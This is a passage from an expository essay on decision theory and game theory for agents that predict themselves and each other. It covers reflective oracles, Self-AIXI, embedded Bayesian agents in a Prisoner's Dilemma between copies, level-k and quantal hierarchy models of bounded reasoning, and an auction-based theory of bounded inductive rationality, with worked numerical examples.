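- If the probability is exactly ½, the oracle may answer yes half the time. Contrary then outputs 1 half the time, as it should.

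So ½ is the only consistent value. If Contrary's query had used 0.7 instead, Contrary would have to output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would return yes 30 per cent of the time.

Some questions have several consistent answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle with the same question about itself but outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Its probability of outputting 1 could then be 0, ½ or 1, depending on the reflective oracle.

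Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for all such questions at once. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close any guess is.

### How players using an oracle reach an equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that maximises causal expected utility. The agent has two acts, 0 and 1, and a model of what each would cause. With utilities between 0 and 1, it constructs a test program that outputs 1 with probability

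½ + (EU(act 1) − EU(act 0)) / 2

This quantity is above ½ exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the quantity is above ½, then takes act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if the answer is no.

In the five-and-ten problem, let $5 have a utility of 0.5 and $10 a utility of 1, and let act 1 be taking the $10. The test program outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. The agent avoids the spurious proof because its designers have supplied the model of what each act would cause. The proof-based agent had to work out that model itself and made its mistake in doing so.

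In matching pennies, let m be the probability that the matcher shows heads and n the probability that her opponent does. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the matcher's test program outputs 1 with probability n, and her opponent's outputs 1 with probability 1 − m. Each player would exploit any bias in the other, so the only consistent values are m = n = ½, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

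Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium in any game of this kind, with any number of players. They also prove that for each equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. In chicken, one oracle would lead Ruth to be bold and Carl to be cautious, and another would do the reverse. Ruth and Carl consult the same oracle, so they can't aim at different equilibria. The oracle therefore works much like a public recommendation that all players expect each other to follow.

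### The grain of truth

These agents start with correct models of each other's programs, but players usually have to learn what the others are doing. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the other players' strategies and updates it after every round. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found that play between such players in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

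A player whose beliefs lack a grain of truth may never learn even a simple pattern. Suppose the matcher believes that her opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias, but he alternates between heads and tails. She will settle on a probability of one half for each face and win half the time. If she had given any positive probability to alternation, she would soon have won every round.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to give all players a grain of truth at once. Suppose Doug has a list of strategies that Ed might use, and Ed has a similar list for Doug. Doug's best response to his uncertainty about Ed may be a strategy that isn't on Ed's list. If Ed adds it, Ed's best response may change to one that isn't on Doug's list, and so on. A solution needs lists that already contain each player's best response to his beliefs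 about the other's strategy, which makes the lists a kind of fixed point.

If each player considers only the strategies in one chosen Nash equilibrium, nobody has anything to learn. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is at the other extreme. It gives some probability to every environment that a program can generate, with more for shorter programs, and then plans optimally. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI.

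*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. It constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors approach a Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium is mixed, the players randomise, although Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to.

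The result also extends to players who don't know the game's rules or payoffs, as long as a program could generate the game. Ordinary Bayesian players can get stuck because they may never try an act they wrongly expect to be bad. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Such players approach a Nash equilibrium.

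### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans all its future actions in advance. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts them instead. It has one prior over environments and another over the policies it might be following.

At each step, Self-AIXI averages over the policies, weighted by how well they fit its past acts. This average is its self-model. For each act available now, it calculates

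value = expected reward now + γ × expected value of continuing as the self-model predicts

where γ is a discount factor below 1, and it chooses the act with the highest value. It therefore optimises only the present act and forecasts the rest, as Rosenthal recommended for players in the chain-store game.

Suppose an agent can take a payoff of 1 now, or invest and then choose between payoffs of 3 and 0. Discounting is negligible. The agent thinks it may be following a careful policy, which would take the 3, or a careless one, which would take the 0. If it gives the careful policy a probability of 0.5, it values investing at 1.5, so it invests. It then compares 3 with 0 and takes the 3. The careless policy would not have done this, so the agent now predicts its own choice correctly and values investing at 3 from then on.

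At each step, the agent improves on the self-model's prediction. The self-model learns this and includes the improvement in its next prediction, so planning one step ahead can gradually become as good as planning far ahead.

The process can also fail to start. If the agent gives the careful policy a probability of only 0.2, investing seems worth 0.6, so it takes the 1 every time and never finds out that it would have taken the 3. Its prior contains a grain of truth, because the careful policy describes what it would do. All its predictions about what happens are correct, but it is wrong about a choice it never reaches. Planning two steps ahead would solve this example, but for any fixed number of steps, the same failure could occur in a longer chain of choices.

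### When self-prediction leads to optimal play

Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's optimal play under certain conditions. One condition is that its self-model has a grain of truth, which they assumed but did not prove. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since shown how to satisfy this condition with reflective oracles.

The proof also assumes that the agent is "sensibly off-policy". An agent's shortfall is the value it could get by planning optimally minus the value it gets by acting as it predicts it will. Under the condition, the shortfall must not be much larger after an unusual act than after the acts the agent normally takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can be at most about 11 per cent larger. The agent that never invests violates the condition. It has no shortfall after taking the 1, because no choices remain, but its shortfall after investing would be 3 −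 0.6 = 2.4.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this condition. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing an environment and a prior favouring short programs for which Self-AIXI never approaches the best policy. The same happens to agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead. If the number of steps grows without limit and calculation errors shrink to zero, the agent approaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even without the condition.

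*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that has no separate models of itself and its environment. AIQI directly predicts how much reward it will collect over a certain number of steps if it takes a given action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight given to rewards. The predicted reward depends on AIQI's later actions, so each prediction of reward also implicitly predicts those actions.

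AIQI also explores by sometimes acting at random. If it does so in 10 per cent of its decisions, then in the example above it will sometimes invest. It will then take the 3 with probability 0.95, because half of its random choices are also right, and it will learn that investing is worth 2.85. Kim and Lee prove that with suitable settings AIQI eventually comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance, if its predictions have a grain of truth. This condition is again circular, since the true rewards depend on AIQI's predictions, and reflective oracles offer a solution here too.

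Kim and Lee also report using their method to prove that Self-AIXI is approximately optimal in the long run without the off-policy condition. This is hard to reconcile with the counterexample unless the two results concern different versions of the agent or different standards of optimality. Exploration may explain the difference, because an agent that keeps trying every action can't hold an untested belief forever.

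### Learning about one's own overrides

A self-model could help Bob, the baseball manager, predict what he will actually do, even when it differs from what he decides. This benefit has little to do with saving effort in planning. Bayesian prediction works the same way whatever produces the acts, provided that the prior has a grain of truth. If Bob always decides against a second pitch out but gives in to pressure 30 per cent of the time, his self-model will eventually predict a second pitch out with probability 0.3.

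An optimal planner like AIXI plans its later actions and assumes that it will carry them out. In Bob's position, it would order a pitchout on the first pitch because it would expect not to order another. An agent like Self-AIXI would consider the risk that it would order another, and so would not order the first. Predicting one's later actions is therefore better than planning them if another procedure may end up choosing them. The theorems about optimal play don't cover this case because they assume that the agent takes the actions it chooses.

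Such a self-model learns the strategy the agent actually plays, but it may not learn the override probability, because the agent's actions alone may not reveal it. Knowing the strategy is enough for Bob's first pitch. But if the experts changed their advice, he would need to know how much of his behaviour had been due to them.

### Predicting acts and observations together

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts (observations and rewards). It therefore can't treat its own choice as evidence about another agent. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" use hypotheses about the whole universe, and each hypothesis assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts.

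When such an agent considers an act, it updates its credence in each universe:

P(universe, given the act) = P(universe) × P(act, given the universe) / P(act)

The agent then uses the new credences to predict what it will observe. The denominator of the formula is the agent's credence that it will take the act it is considering. Levi and Spohn say a deliberating agent shouldn't have such a credence, but Meulemans and colleagues give it one. They also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has positive probability, so the denominator is never zero.

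An agent's action is evidence about its environment only if the prior links the agent's policy to that environment. If the two are independent under the prior, an embedded agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a link is reasonable because agents often resemble each other. AI systems may share a base model, organisms may share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. A universe with two copies of one program also has a shorter description than a universe with two different programs of similar length, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every prior of the type AIXI uses contains such links.

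The link can also speed up learning. Suppose Doug and Ed run the same program, and Doug's prior gives that program a probability of 1/1,000 for each of them. If he treats the two as independent, the true pair has a probability of one in a million. If he instead assigns a probability of 0.1 to their being copies, this rises to about 1/9,900. A standard theorem limits the total prediction error over all future rounds to about 20 bits in the first case and 13 bits in the second. These are upper limits, so the actual gain may be smaller. The link would also slow learning about some pairs of different programs.

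### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is best according to its own beliefs when it treats its own actions as evidence. Each player's beliefs about how the game will actually go must also be correct. In the approximate version, a player's probabilities for events may differ from the true ones by up to ε.

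Even if a player is certain to take one act, the definition requires her beliefs about what would follow her other acts. Meulemans and colleagues treat these as limits of beliefs that give every act at least a small probability, much as Selten did with trembles. Suppose Doug believes that he and Ed will both make a normal effort with probability 1 − ε and both make an extra effort with probability ε. However small ε is, Doug expects that if he makes an extra effort, Ed will too. He therefore expects a payoff of 2 from a normal effort and 1 from an extra effort, so he chooses the normal effort. If Ed reasons in the same way, they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium.

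If Doug instead gives the probability ε to making an extra effort while Ed makes a normal one, he expects 3 from an extra effort, and the equilibrium fails. As ε shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs lead to the same prediction about what will happen, so we can't tell which is right by observing the game.

In an embedded equilibrium, the players don't have this freedom, because they all share one probability distribution over the universes that the situation allows and use it to judge acts that nobody takes. For example, the distribution might reflect that a designer made the players copies of one another. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the reverse isn't true. A Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium in which each player assumes that the others' policies would stay the same if it changed its own.

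The main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games and makes these assumptions:

- Players see all past acts and know their own payoffs.
- Each player's joint prediction has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty.
- Each player always follows the best policy by its own joint prediction.

Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. If they also have the same joint prediction, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

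### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Meulemans and colleagues apply the theorem to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Doug and Ed's. The players are identical but don't know it, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy and otherwise thinks the other has an independently drawn policy.

Let α be 0.1. To put numbers on the prior, suppose that a randomly drawn policy has a 0.05 probability of always making an extra effort against someone who does the same. Otherwise, it has an even chance in each round of switching to a normal effort, if it hasn't already done so. The probability that it makes an extra effort in the first k rounds is then

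m = 0.05 + 0.95 × (½)ᵏ

Copies would both do this with probability m, and independent players with probability m². After k rounds in which both have made an extra effort, Doug's credence that Ed is a copy is therefore

c = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Normal effort has a higher expected payoff for Doug exactly when c is above one half.

| Round | Credence that Ed is a copy | Value of normal effort | Value of extra effort |
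|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

In round 5 the credence is 0.504, just enough for Doug to make a normal effort. Ed reasons the same way, so he does too. Another matching choice makes it more likely that they are copies, and they cooperate from then on.

If Ed were a different program that always made an extra effort, Doug would get 0 instead of 1 in round 5. Doug would then know from the mismatch that Ed wasn't a copy, and would go back to making an extra effort. With this prior, the mistake lowers his payoff in only one round.

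The outcome depends heavily on α. As k grows, m approaches 0.05, so c can exceed one half only if α is above 0.05/1.05, about 0.048. If α is 0.04, Doug and Ed make an extra effort forever, even though they are copies and have matched in every round. This outcome is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues justify a large α by appealing to simplicity, but how much simpler one universe is than another depends partly on the programming language used to describe them.

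### Whether the match is a reason to cooperate

A causal decision theorist can accept every prediction in this example and still reject Doug's choice. In round 5, Doug's overall credence that Ed will make a normal effort is about 0.27. If he holds this fixed, normal effort has an expected value of 0.54 and extra effort 1.54. Mutual normal effort isn't ratifiable either, because once Doug has decided on it and is sure Ed will do the same, extra effort would get him 3.

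Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal theory treats an act as an intervention from outside the system. This is correct for an agent that is separate from what it models, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting. They argue that ignoring the evidence from its own choice would make the agent's predictions less accurate.

The argument about accuracy supports the joint predictions better than the choice. Someone who has seen Doug's act can predict Ed's more accurately by taking it into account, and a causal theorist can accept this. The dispute is about what Doug should assume when he considers an act he won't take. Once both players always make a normal effort, they observe nothing that would help settle it.

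A causal reasoner can also end up cooperating, though for what Meulemans and colleagues regard as the wrong reason. Suppose Doug doesn't know how the game works and assigns probability α to the hypothesis that Ed's act is a direct copy of his own. He will then cooperate under almost the same conditions as in the example, because he thinks his effort may cause Ed's. If players are unsure about causes, the subjective embedded equilibria are mathematically the same as the subjective equilibria of agents with separate beliefs. The difference is that a high prior probability is easier to justify for similarity between agents than for a mechanism that copies acts.

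### Beliefs that the agent never tests

The problem of untested beliefs gets worse if players don't know their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in such environments, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its habits would bring disaster, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it is wrong. Convergence to a subjective embedded equilibrium then guarantees accurate predictions of what will happen, but not good choices.

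An embedded agent that treats its acts as evidence can get stuck in another way. It may avoid a harmless but unusual act because it believes that taking it would reveal that it lives in a bad universe. Demski and Garrabrant's robot made this mistake when it avoided the right-hand path because only a damaged robot would take it.

Learning contributes to the problem. At first, the agent is unsure which policy it is following, so it can imagine various acts without imagining that a fixed calculation has a different result. Meulemans and colleagues present this as an alternative to logical counterfactuals. But as the agent's self-model becomes accurate, the probability of any act it doesn't take approaches zero. Its beliefs about such acts then depend on increasingly unlikely universes in which it is an unusual kind of agent.

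A Bayesian agent does some exploring by default because information can be valuable, but a large enough expected loss from disaster can outweigh that value. Thompson sampling and random exploration make the agent try things anyway, which is dangerous if some acts are disastrous. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent that has disabled itself still counts as optimal in the long run, because no policy could do better from that position. They leave open how an embedded agent can explore both safely and thoroughly.

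### From ideal agents to language models

No computer can run these agents exactly. An embedded agent with an ordinary universal prior lies outside its own set of hypotheses, for the same reason that AIXI does. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter have shown that one such agent, joint AIXI, can fail to learn certain sequences of acts and percepts. To restore the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues give their agents either a reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions about the universal predictor. The new oracle excludes programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary answers. With the new oracle, all agents must use the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before acting.

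Whichever oracle is used, all the agents must consult the same one. Meulemans and colleagues call the result "precomputed consistency", because the oracle in effect solves the problem of mutual prediction before the agents meet. Agents with separately built predictors would not be guaranteed this consistency. Practical approximations will probably also lack a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

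They nevertheless see large language models as a practical counterpart to their agents, because one network can predict both its own outputs and what it will observe next. Such models learn by adjusting gradually to batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted itself better than a second model did, although the second had been trained on the first one's actual answers. It continued to do so after the researchers changed its behaviour. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones. These results suggest that a model can have some information about itself that others don't get from its recorded behaviour. They don't show that it uses such predictions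 when choosing what to do, or that it treats its own choice as evidence about its copies.

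## Bounded reasoners without complete self-prediction

The idealised agents of the previous section avoid contradiction by consulting an oracle that no computer can fully provide. People and ordinary programs have to use more limited methods. A player can stop after a few steps of thinking about what others expect of her, so that she never has to predict the choice she is making. Or an agent can leave its own choice unpredicted and judge advice by the rewards it receives when it follows that advice.

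### Level-k reasoning

In chicken, Ruth's best act depends on what Carl will do, which depends on what he expects her to do, and so on without end. Equilibrium theories avoid the regress by requiring the players' beliefs about each other to be correct, which economists call mutual consistency. Level-k reasoning, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the 1990s, drops this requirement. A level-0 player picks an act at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

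Ruth and Carl get 6 each if both are cautious and 0 each if both are bold. If only one is bold, the bold driver gets 7 and the cautious one gets 2.

- At level 1, Ruth thinks Carl is equally likely to do either. Caution is worth 4 and boldness 3.5, so she is cautious.
- At level 2, she expects Carl to be cautious. Boldness is worth 7 and caution 6, so she is bold.
- At level 3, she expects Carl to be bold. Caution is worth 2 and boldness 0, so she is cautious.

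A level-3 Ruth's reasoning does include a prediction about herself, because she thinks that Carl expects her to be cautious. But the Ruth she imagines in Carl's mind reasons only to level 1. She can work out what that simpler Ruth would do without knowing what she will do herself, so her reasoning never becomes circular. This requires her to assume that Carl reasons less far than she does, which can be wrong. If both drivers are at level 2, each expects the other to swerve, so neither does, and they crash.

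Researchers often study these levels with the beauty contest, in which everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. Real guesses cluster around 33 and 22. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels, and an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many experiments.

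A person's level may not be a fixed trait. In 2015, Georganas, Healy and Weber found that people's levels were mostly stable within a family of similar games but not between families. A low level doesn't necessarily reflect limited ability either. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* gives the example of a lawyer who has often faced the same opponent. She may stop reasoning early because she has learned that he isn't rational, or that he doesn't think she is.

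### Quantal response

Level-k players may be wrong about each other, but they never fail to pick the act that looks best to them. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, from 1995, makes the opposite change. Beliefs are correct, but players make errors, and the errors are rarer the more they cost. In the usual version, the probability of an act a is

P(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / (the sum of the same expression over all acts)

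where U(a) is the act's expected utility and β measures how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best act. With a β of 10, the equilibrium of chicken in which both drivers behave alike has each of them cautious with probability 0.65, close to the 2/3 of the mixed Nash equilibrium.

These errors are a poor model of the pressure on Bob, the baseball manager. Suppose that on the second pitch, pitching out is worth 8 to him and not pitching out is worth 10. With a β of about 0.42, he pitches out with probability 0.3, which matches his override probability. But if he has already pitched out once, a second pitch out is worth 20 less, and the formula lowers the probability to about 0.0001. Pressure that doesn't depend on the stakes would leave it at 0.3.

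### The Quantal Hierarchy model

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, combine the two ideas. Their players have a default way of acting, the prior p(a), and need to process information to depart from it. A player chooses the probabilities f(a) that maximise

expected utility − (1/β) × Σ f(a) × log(f(a) / p(a))

The sum measures how far her behaviour has moved from the default. The solution is f(a) = p(a) × e^(β × U(a)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the default gives every act the same probability, this is the quantal response formula, with β now representing the player's resources for thinking.

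The second parameter, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly these resources run out. The player's own choice gets β, the reasoning she attributes to the other player gets βγ, the reasoning that he attributes to her gets βγ², and so on. At depth k, the formula becomes

f(a) = p(a) × Z_next^(1/γ) × e^(βγᵏ × U(a)) / Z

Z_next is Z one level deeper, after act a. It represents the value of what can follow the act, and the exponent 1/γ corrects for the fewer resources used to calculate it. Once βγᵏ is close to zero, a player at depth k follows the default, and the chain stops.

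In chicken, the drivers choose at the same time, so the deeper levels are the same whichever act Ruth considers. Z_next therefore cancels, and her expectations about Carl enter through U. Let β = 10 and γ = 0.1. The calculation starts at the lowest level, with a driver who picks at random.

| Whose reasoning | Resources | Other driver cautious | Value of caution | Value of boldness | Probability of caution |
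|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, as she thinks Carl sees her | 0.1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.51 |
| Carl, as Ruth sees him | 1 | 0.51 | 4.05 | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Ruth herself | 10 | 0.61 | 4.45 | 4.30 | 0.83 |

A fourth level would have resources of 0.01 and would hardly change these figures. Under level-k reasoning, Carl at level 2 would be certain that Ruth will be cautious, so he would be bold. Here he thinks her choice is barely better than random, so he leans towards caution too.

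Evans and Prokopenko call this partial self-reference, a term they take from earlier work on logic. Ruth reasons about her own reasoning, but she can break the chain at any point and discard the rest. Her reasoning also contains no negation. Contrary, the program that ran its predictor and did the opposite, produced a contradiction because its output had to differ from the prediction of that same output. Ruth's 0.83 doesn't conflict with the 0.51 two levels down, because the two figures belong to players with different resources.

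The parameters can reproduce several older theories. Evans and Prokopenko illustrate some of these theories with a player who asks for a percentage of a pie. A "fairness calculator" values accepting at the percentage left over and rejecting at 50. If it rejects, the player gets nothing.

| Parameters | Behaviour | Request |
|---|---|---|
| β unlimited, γ = 1 | Backward induction | 49 |
| β unlimited, γ = 0 | No thought about the other's response | 100 |
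| β limited, γ = 1 | A form of quantal response equilibrium | Uncertain; both sides err |
| β = 0 | The default | Any, with equal probability |

Level-k reasoning is the case where resources are unlimited down to some depth and zero below it. A negative β describes a player who favours worse acts.

The limit at γ = 1 is easy to interpret when a game has a last move to reason back from, but Chicken has no such move. With β at 10 and no discount, successive levels would keep alternating between near-certain caution and near-certain boldness and never settle at the equilibrium value of 0.65. The modeler has to impose mutual consistency in Chicken because adding levels doesn't produce it.

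When a player moves more than once, the discount also applies to her own later moves. Like Bob, she expects to be more prone to error later, although she still makes an error less often when it would reduce her payoff more.

### How well the model fits behaviour

Evans and Prokopenko fitted five theories to published experiments. They repeatedly fitted the parameters to half the data and measured the errors on the other half, which guards against a theory doing well merely because it has more parameters. The table gives each theory's average rank, where 1 is best.

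| Type of game | Quantal Hierarchy | Quantal response | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Beauty contest | 1.83 | 1.17 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Centipede | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Bargaining | 1.27 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. By backward induction, the first player should end the game at once, but people usually let the pot grow for several moves. In the six-move version, the new model's error was 0.35, compared with 1.12 for quantal response.

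The model's clearest advantages are in the centipede and bargaining games, where players move in turn. It does about as well as quantal response in market entry, where everyone decides at once whether to enter a market with limited room. In the beauty contest, where the levels are steps in players' reasoning rather than actual moves, quantal response did better for five of the six groups. The data therefore support the idea that people reason less well about later moves more strongly than the idea that they reason less well about what others think of them.

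The model also matches the average guess in twelve beauty contests almost exactly, for example 36.73 against an actual 36.75. This is weak evidence, since the model uses two adjustable parameters to match one average. The market entry results are more informative because they show how the fitted parameters changed as players gained experience. Between the first and the fifth round, β rose from about 5 to 92, while γ stayed between 0.24 and 0.29. But β depends on the size of the payoffs, so it can't be used to compare how rational people are in different games. In economics, *Bounded strategic reasoning explains crisis emergence in multi-agent market games* (2022) applies the model to traders.

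### Opponents who may reason further

All these hierarchies assume that a player can predict what the others will do because she thinks they reason less deeply than she does. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, tested this assumption with 235 students in Toronto. The students chose actions in several games against an opponent who had already played. For each game, they then made a series of choices between playing it and taking a sum of money, which showed how much the game was worth to them.

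In one game the opponent had a dominant act. A participant who trusted him to choose it could count on exactly $12. In the other game, her payoffs in dollars were:

| Participant's act | Opponent: A | Opponent: B | Opponent: C | Opponent: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| b | 4 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| d | 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

An opponent who looks only at his own payoffs would choose C, and every chain of best responses that starts there leads him to B or C. If the participant is sure he will choose B, she can get $14 by choosing b. Otherwise, she can choose a and get $12 or $13. A participant who reasons in levels and thinks her opponent is rational should therefore value this game above $12 and prefer it to the first.

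But each of the opponent's four acts is a best response to something she might do. If she believes only that he is rational, and can't tell how he reasons, she can't rule out A or D. If she thinks all four are equally likely, her best act is worth $9 on average, so she should prefer the first game.

Halevy and colleagues looked at 343 pairs of valuations from participants who had chosen the strategic act in the first game. In 55 per cent of the pairs, participants valued the first game at least as highly as the second, which contradicts all the level-based models. This rose to 64 per cent among participants confident that their opponent was rational. The sums of money went up in steps of 25 cents, so 29 pairs may have looked like ties even though the participant slightly preferred the second game. Even if all 29 were such cases, 47 per cent of the pairs would still contradict the models.

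This is good evidence that many people trust an opponent to have reasons without being able to reconstruct them. It isn't clear that they do so because they think the opponent is cleverer. Each participant faced both an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics, and 72 per cent of those whom the researchers could compare either fitted the level-based models against both opponents or fitted them against neither. About 12 per cent fitted the models only against the undergraduate, as expected if they found the doctoral student too hard to follow, but 16 per cent fitted them only against the doctoral student.

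### Judging advice by its results

An agent that can't model its opponent, or itself, can still keep track of which advice has worked well. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) base a standard of rationality on this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems, each with finitely many options. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

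The agent also has a set of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and attaches a number to it, called the promised reward. The set might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time limit. A round can serve as a test of a hypothesis if the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the promised reward.

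A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent needs grounds for rejecting it. The hypothesis's record must fall without limit over those rounds, so the agent must test it infinitely often and find that it keeps promising too much.

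Neither condition uses the probability that the agent will take an option, which evidential expected utility needs as a denominator. The agent estimates a reward only for the option it takes, and a hypothesis's record includes only the rounds in which the agent took the option that hypothesis recommended. The agent therefore complies with Spohn's ban on credences about one's own options. It also doesn't need to know what reward it would have received from an option it didn't take, the question that proof-based agents got wrong.

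Oesterheld and colleagues show the benefit with an offer much like Contrary. One option always pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this round, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew all logical facts would know which option it was going to take, and would then see that the other was better. Now take a bounded agent and a hypothesis that always recommends the first option and promises ½. The first option always pays that amount, so the hypothesis's record is always exactly 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least ½. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn that much on average, which requires taking the first option almost always.

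Whatever the agent chooses, it gets ½ less in every round than the other option would have paid. If it takes the ½, the second option would have paid 1, and if it takes the second option, it gets 0. Many theories of learning require this shortfall, called regret, to become negligible, which is impossible here unless the agent can randomise in a way the offer doesn't depend on. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomising.

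By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if doing so pays well every time, including when the agent does it as a test. The predictor must therefore be able to foresee them. Otherwise, the tests mislead the agent in the same way random exploration would.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent as an ordinary program that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so it loses money if it promised too much. Every account also gets a small allowance, so that hypotheses that have run out of money can eventually bid again.

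In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, but the amount handed out per round shrinks towards zero. Because no account can go below zero, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. After 1,000 rounds, the total allowance is about 12.3, an average of 0.012 per round.

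This agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a time limit can't itself be computed within that limit, and so isn't one of its own hypotheses. Unlike the learning agents of the previous section, it doesn't need a grain of truth, meaning a hypothesis that describes the world correctly, because it compares hypotheses by the rewards they bring.

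### Betting on digits of π

Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π shows what the theory adds to the usual theory. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known sum x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π (0 or 1). The digit soon becomes impossible to calculate in practice, but intuitively the agent should take the bet when x is below ½ and the sum when x is above ½.

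The agent learns to do this in three steps:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x.
2. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.45. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests pay 0.5 on average, and after 1,000 tests the record is about +50. The agent can't go on rejecting it, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.45. The same holds for any promise below ½.
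3. The estimate is therefore at least as high as the larger of x and ½, in the limit. The agent may not overestimate, so it must earn that much on average. It can do this only by choosing whichever option is better in nearly every round.

A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.9 overestimates the reward by an average of about 0.4 per test, so the agent may reject it. The argument assumes that no quick calculation predicts the digits better than chance. This seems true, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't know of a proof. They prove the result for any option whose rewards look random to an agent with limited computing time.

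The same method would let Bob allow for pressure without estimating its probability. With the payoffs of 10 and 8, deciding against a pitch out yields 9.4 on average despite the pressure, so a hypothesis that predicts slightly less will not overestimate the payoff in the long run. Bob's estimate would rise to 9.4 even if he never worked out how much of the shortfall was due to pressure.

### Games between inductive agents

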